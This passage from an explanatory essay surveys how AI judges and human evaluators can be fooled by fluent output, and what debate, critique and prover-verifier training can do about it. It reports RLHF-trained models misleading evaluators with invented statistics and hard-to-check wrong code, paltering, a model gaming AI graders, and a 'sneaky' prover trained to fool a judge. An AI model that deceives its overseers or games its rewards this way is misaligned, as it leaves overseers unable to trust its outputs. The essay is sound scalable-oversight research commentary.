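| Questions, judgments of arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training raised the share of outputs that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly changed how many were correct. The people checking programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't putting in less effort. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem.

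The trained model's wrong programs were less readable, with more complicated logic and fewer helper functions, so they aren't an example of fluency hiding errors. People had trouble following the programs and relied on their own tests instead, and some of the wrong programs passed all of them.

The question-answering results are closer to a fluency effect. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent. One started by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, the arguments were more coherent and their invented evidence more convincing. The model supported one wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the person checking it cited them as a reason to agree. But made-up statistics are also false content, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of style.

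The time limits matter too. People had the passage containing the evidence, but only three minutes to answer a question about it. At about 5,000 tokens, the passage takes most readers well over ten minutes to read. The participants' error rate of 58.5% was worse than tossing a coin, so the arguments seem to have misled them. With more time, they would presumably have made fewer mistakes.

A later review of the code casts doubt on these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. In a version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they concede that this evidence is "not comprehensive",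 but they believe the bugs alone are serious enough to undermine the original conclusions.

If they are right, the experiment is weak evidence about what ordinary training does. It may still be evidence about how people judge outputs, since they accepted many wrong ones, even if a faulty training setup was needed to produce them.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) supports part of the original claim with a different measure. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top rating from evaluators, which the paper reports as a 48% increase. On one of the paper's benchmarks, the responses also contained more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to mislead). These results show that ratings and misleading language rose together, but not that evaluators became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

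Current models have drawn similar complaints. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is a commentator's impression, and the behavior could have causes other than training on a judge's scores.

### Judging research proposals

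Wen and colleagues could look up the correct answers, but a research proposal has none, and it may take months of work to find out whether the idea was good. Developers nevertheless hope to automate AI safety research, which would require a way to choose between proposals.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can do this. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts, including one about what research would help when an AI system does well on security tests but new attacks keep getting through. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

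The researchers' initial preferences between proposals agreed with those of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs where a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. For the 92 pairs that remained, they estimate that another expert would agree with the label 77% of the time.

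The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time. The other 18 models, including some that were among the best at other tasks, all scored close enough to 50% that they could have been guessing. The lowest scored about 41%. Fable 5 did better with more reasoning, rising from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest.

Low accuracy doesn't show that the models mistook fluency for quality, because the same model wrote and polished all the proposals, so they probably differed little in fluency. Baig and colleagues found two other causes. Swapping the order of a pair changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, despite instructions not to focus on this. For 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same prompt, removing the prompt raised accuracy by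 17 points.

Fable 5 agreed with the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same setup, it agreed with them on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs. That would be far worse than guessing, and would suggest that the model's criteria consistently differed from the experts'.

The experts' preferences are also an uncertain standard. Nobody carried out the projects, so we don't know which proposals would have worked. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the text, and in another 6% both found it confusing, so presentation may have affected the human labels too. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for people or models to form a considered opinion.

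A larger benchmark wouldn't necessarily have better labels. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 1,099 machine-learning proposals from conference submissions and labelled them with the reviewers' soundness scores. That many items would make a model's score much more precise. But the labels don't reflect flaws the reviewers missed, and reviewers in the medical experiments missed most planted errors.

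Models do much better at research when the results provide feedback. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems with measurable outcomes. The model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best of the human experts' attempts with less than half as much computing. The two benchmarks test different skills, so this doesn't prove that feedback explains the difference, but it does show that a model can judge untested proposals poorly and still be very good at experimental research.

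### Debate

One response to these difficulties is to give the judge better arguments through debate. Two AI systems defend different answers and criticize each other, and a judge that knows less than they do picks the winner. Proponents hope that exposing a false argument is easier than defending one. If so, a judge could supervise systems much more capable than itself.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested this with people arguing about the same kind of long passages that Wen and colleagues used. The judges saw only the parts of the passages that the debaters quoted. They chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single expert who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

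Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models do the debating in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges got 88% of the questions right, compared with 60% without help, and model judges got 76%, compared with 48%. When the researchers optimized the debaters to be more persuasive, the judges became more accurate, so persuasion must have helped the side with the right answer more than the other side.

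That is the most encouraging evidence for debate, but it depends on the setup. A program checked the debaters' quotations against the passage, so a debater couldn't pass off invented quotations as real, as Wen and colleagues' trained model sometimes did. The debaters had also read the passage and the judges hadn't, so the judges had a lot to learn from them.

The benefits of debate are less clear when the judge has the same information as the debaters. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on several kinds of problem, including maths and programming. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser arguing for a randomly assigned answer. They also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judges couldn't see. On the other problems, results were mixed when debate was compared with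 a judge working alone.

Debate could reduce the effect of fluency if the same model argues both sides, because the two arguments should be about equally fluent and a fixed bonus for fluency would cancel out. A judge that reliably picks the correct answer when styles match could then do well, even if it would otherwise choose a polished wrong answer over a plain correct one.

Debate doesn't cancel out the bonus for fluency if the truth is harder to present well. An honest debater may have to admit uncertainty, and judges can mark down a correct answer for hedging. The correct argument might also be long and technical while the wrong one is short and intuitive. If fluent prose makes errors harder to notice, matching the debaters' styles won't help the judge see them. Debate also won't help much if the judge and the debaters share a misconception.

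A small change to the existing experiments would test this. The researchers could rewrite the arguments, keeping the same claims and quotations, so that only the honest side is fluent in some debates and only the dishonest side is fluent in others. If the judge's accuracy stayed the same, that would be much better evidence that debate favors truth over presentation.

### Critique

Critique requires less from the AI system. A model lists possible flaws in a piece of work, and a judge, either a person or another model, decides whether they are real. This assumes that the judge can recognize a real flaw when shown one, even if the judge wouldn't have found it alone.

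*Self-critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) found that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. People had deliberately written some of these flaws to be misleading. This makes the test more relevant than most, because research on helping human evaluators has mostly not used subtle, misleading errors, as Wen and colleagues point out.

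In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model to criticize code. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. It also reported some bugs that did not exist, which could lead a reviewer to reject working code. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone but reported fewer nonexistent ones.

False criticisms can easily outnumber real ones when most of the work is sound. Suppose 10 of 100 programs contain a bug. A critic that flags 8 of them and 20% of the other 90 will produce 26 complaints, of which 18 are false. If the judge believes any complaint that sounds expert, it will still mistake fluency for correctness, but in the criticism instead of the original work. Similarly, when Jiang and colleagues asked o3 only about fabrication, it cast doubt on most of the real papers too.

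The best criticisms are ones the judge can check without relying on the critic. For code, this could be an input that someone can run to see the program fail. For a paper, it could be two passages that contradict each other. Criticisms such as "the experiments are limited" can't be checked this way, and a model rewarded for persuading the judge has an incentive to write them well.

### Explanations that are easy to check

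A developer can also train a model to write solutions that a weaker judge can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this on school maths problems. They rewarded a "helpful" model for correct solutions that convinced a small judge, and a "sneaky" model for wrong solutions that convinced it. They regularly retrained the judge on solutions from both models, using the known answers to the problems.

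People with limited time then checked the solutions. As training went on, they judged the helpful model's solutions more accurately and the sneaky model's less accurately. The helpful model's solutions were easier to check, but it got fewer answers right than a model trained only for correctness.

This method assumes that developers have enough problems with known answers to keep correcting the judge, and that what helps a small model check a solution also helps people. The judge doesn't have to be able to resist persuasive errors at the start. Correcting the judge repeatedly is the main difference from Wen and colleagues' setup, in which the reward stayed fixed while the model learned to exploit it. Here, wrong solutions that fool the judge in one round are used as examples of wrong answers in the next.

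The sneaky model also shows a risk of training against a judge, since its wrong solutions became more convincing to people even though the judge kept improving. It is unclear how well the method would work for research proposals, because nobody has a supply of known answers for them. Training on maths might teach a model to explain each step of a research plan clearly, but the plan could still rest on a bad guess about what will work.

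All of these experiments used models that are now old. Stronger judges should be better at following arguments and checking criticisms, but stronger models will also be better at producing misleading ones.

### When to rely on a judge

A judge can decide alone when its mistakes do little harm and something else is likely to catch them. For example, it could choose which of 100 programs to test first, or which student essays a teacher should read most carefully. A fluency effect would make these choices somewhat worse, but the tests or the teacher would still determine the outcome. A judge can also do most routine marking when it has verified reference answers, as Claude had in the solar-cell study.

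frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a post on LessWrong, proposes a similar division for safety research. AI systems can take on tasks whose results are numbers that anyone can easily verify, while people decide which numbers are worth improving. Some important questions don't fit, such as whether a safety technique will still work on more capable models.

Even a good numerical measure needs a second one that the AI system hasn't optimized. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents searched for ways to reduce ten known faults in small models, using a set of benchmarks to measure progress. Anthropic researchers then tested the best methods on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used and in open-ended audits. The improvements held up, including on models up to 4.7 times larger.

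A judge whose scores will train a model needs outside checks, because its accuracy on today's outputs may not last as the model learns what scores well. The developer should regularly take a random sample of high-scoring outputs and use tests or experts to determine which are correct. The experts need enough time to check properly, unlike the people who had three minutes per passage. If the judge's scores keep rising while correctness stays flat, the developer should stop training until they find out why.

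People should make the final decision when a mistake would be serious and they can't quickly check for one, as when accepting a scientific paper or choosing a safety research program. A learned judge can still help by pointing out specific problems for them to verify. They should give its overall score little weight unless it has accurately judged similar work whose quality later became known.

Before using a judge to train or supervise AI, developers should run the four-cell test on the kind of work it will grade. If the judge passes, a second test takes little compute. Developers generate 100 answers to each of several hundred problems with known solutions, then compare the accuracy of a random answer with that of the answer the judge scores highest among 10 and among 100. If the top picks from 100 have higher scores than those from 10 but are no more accurate, the extra selection is mostly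 rewarding something other than correctness. Training a model on the same scores would probably reinforce the same thing.
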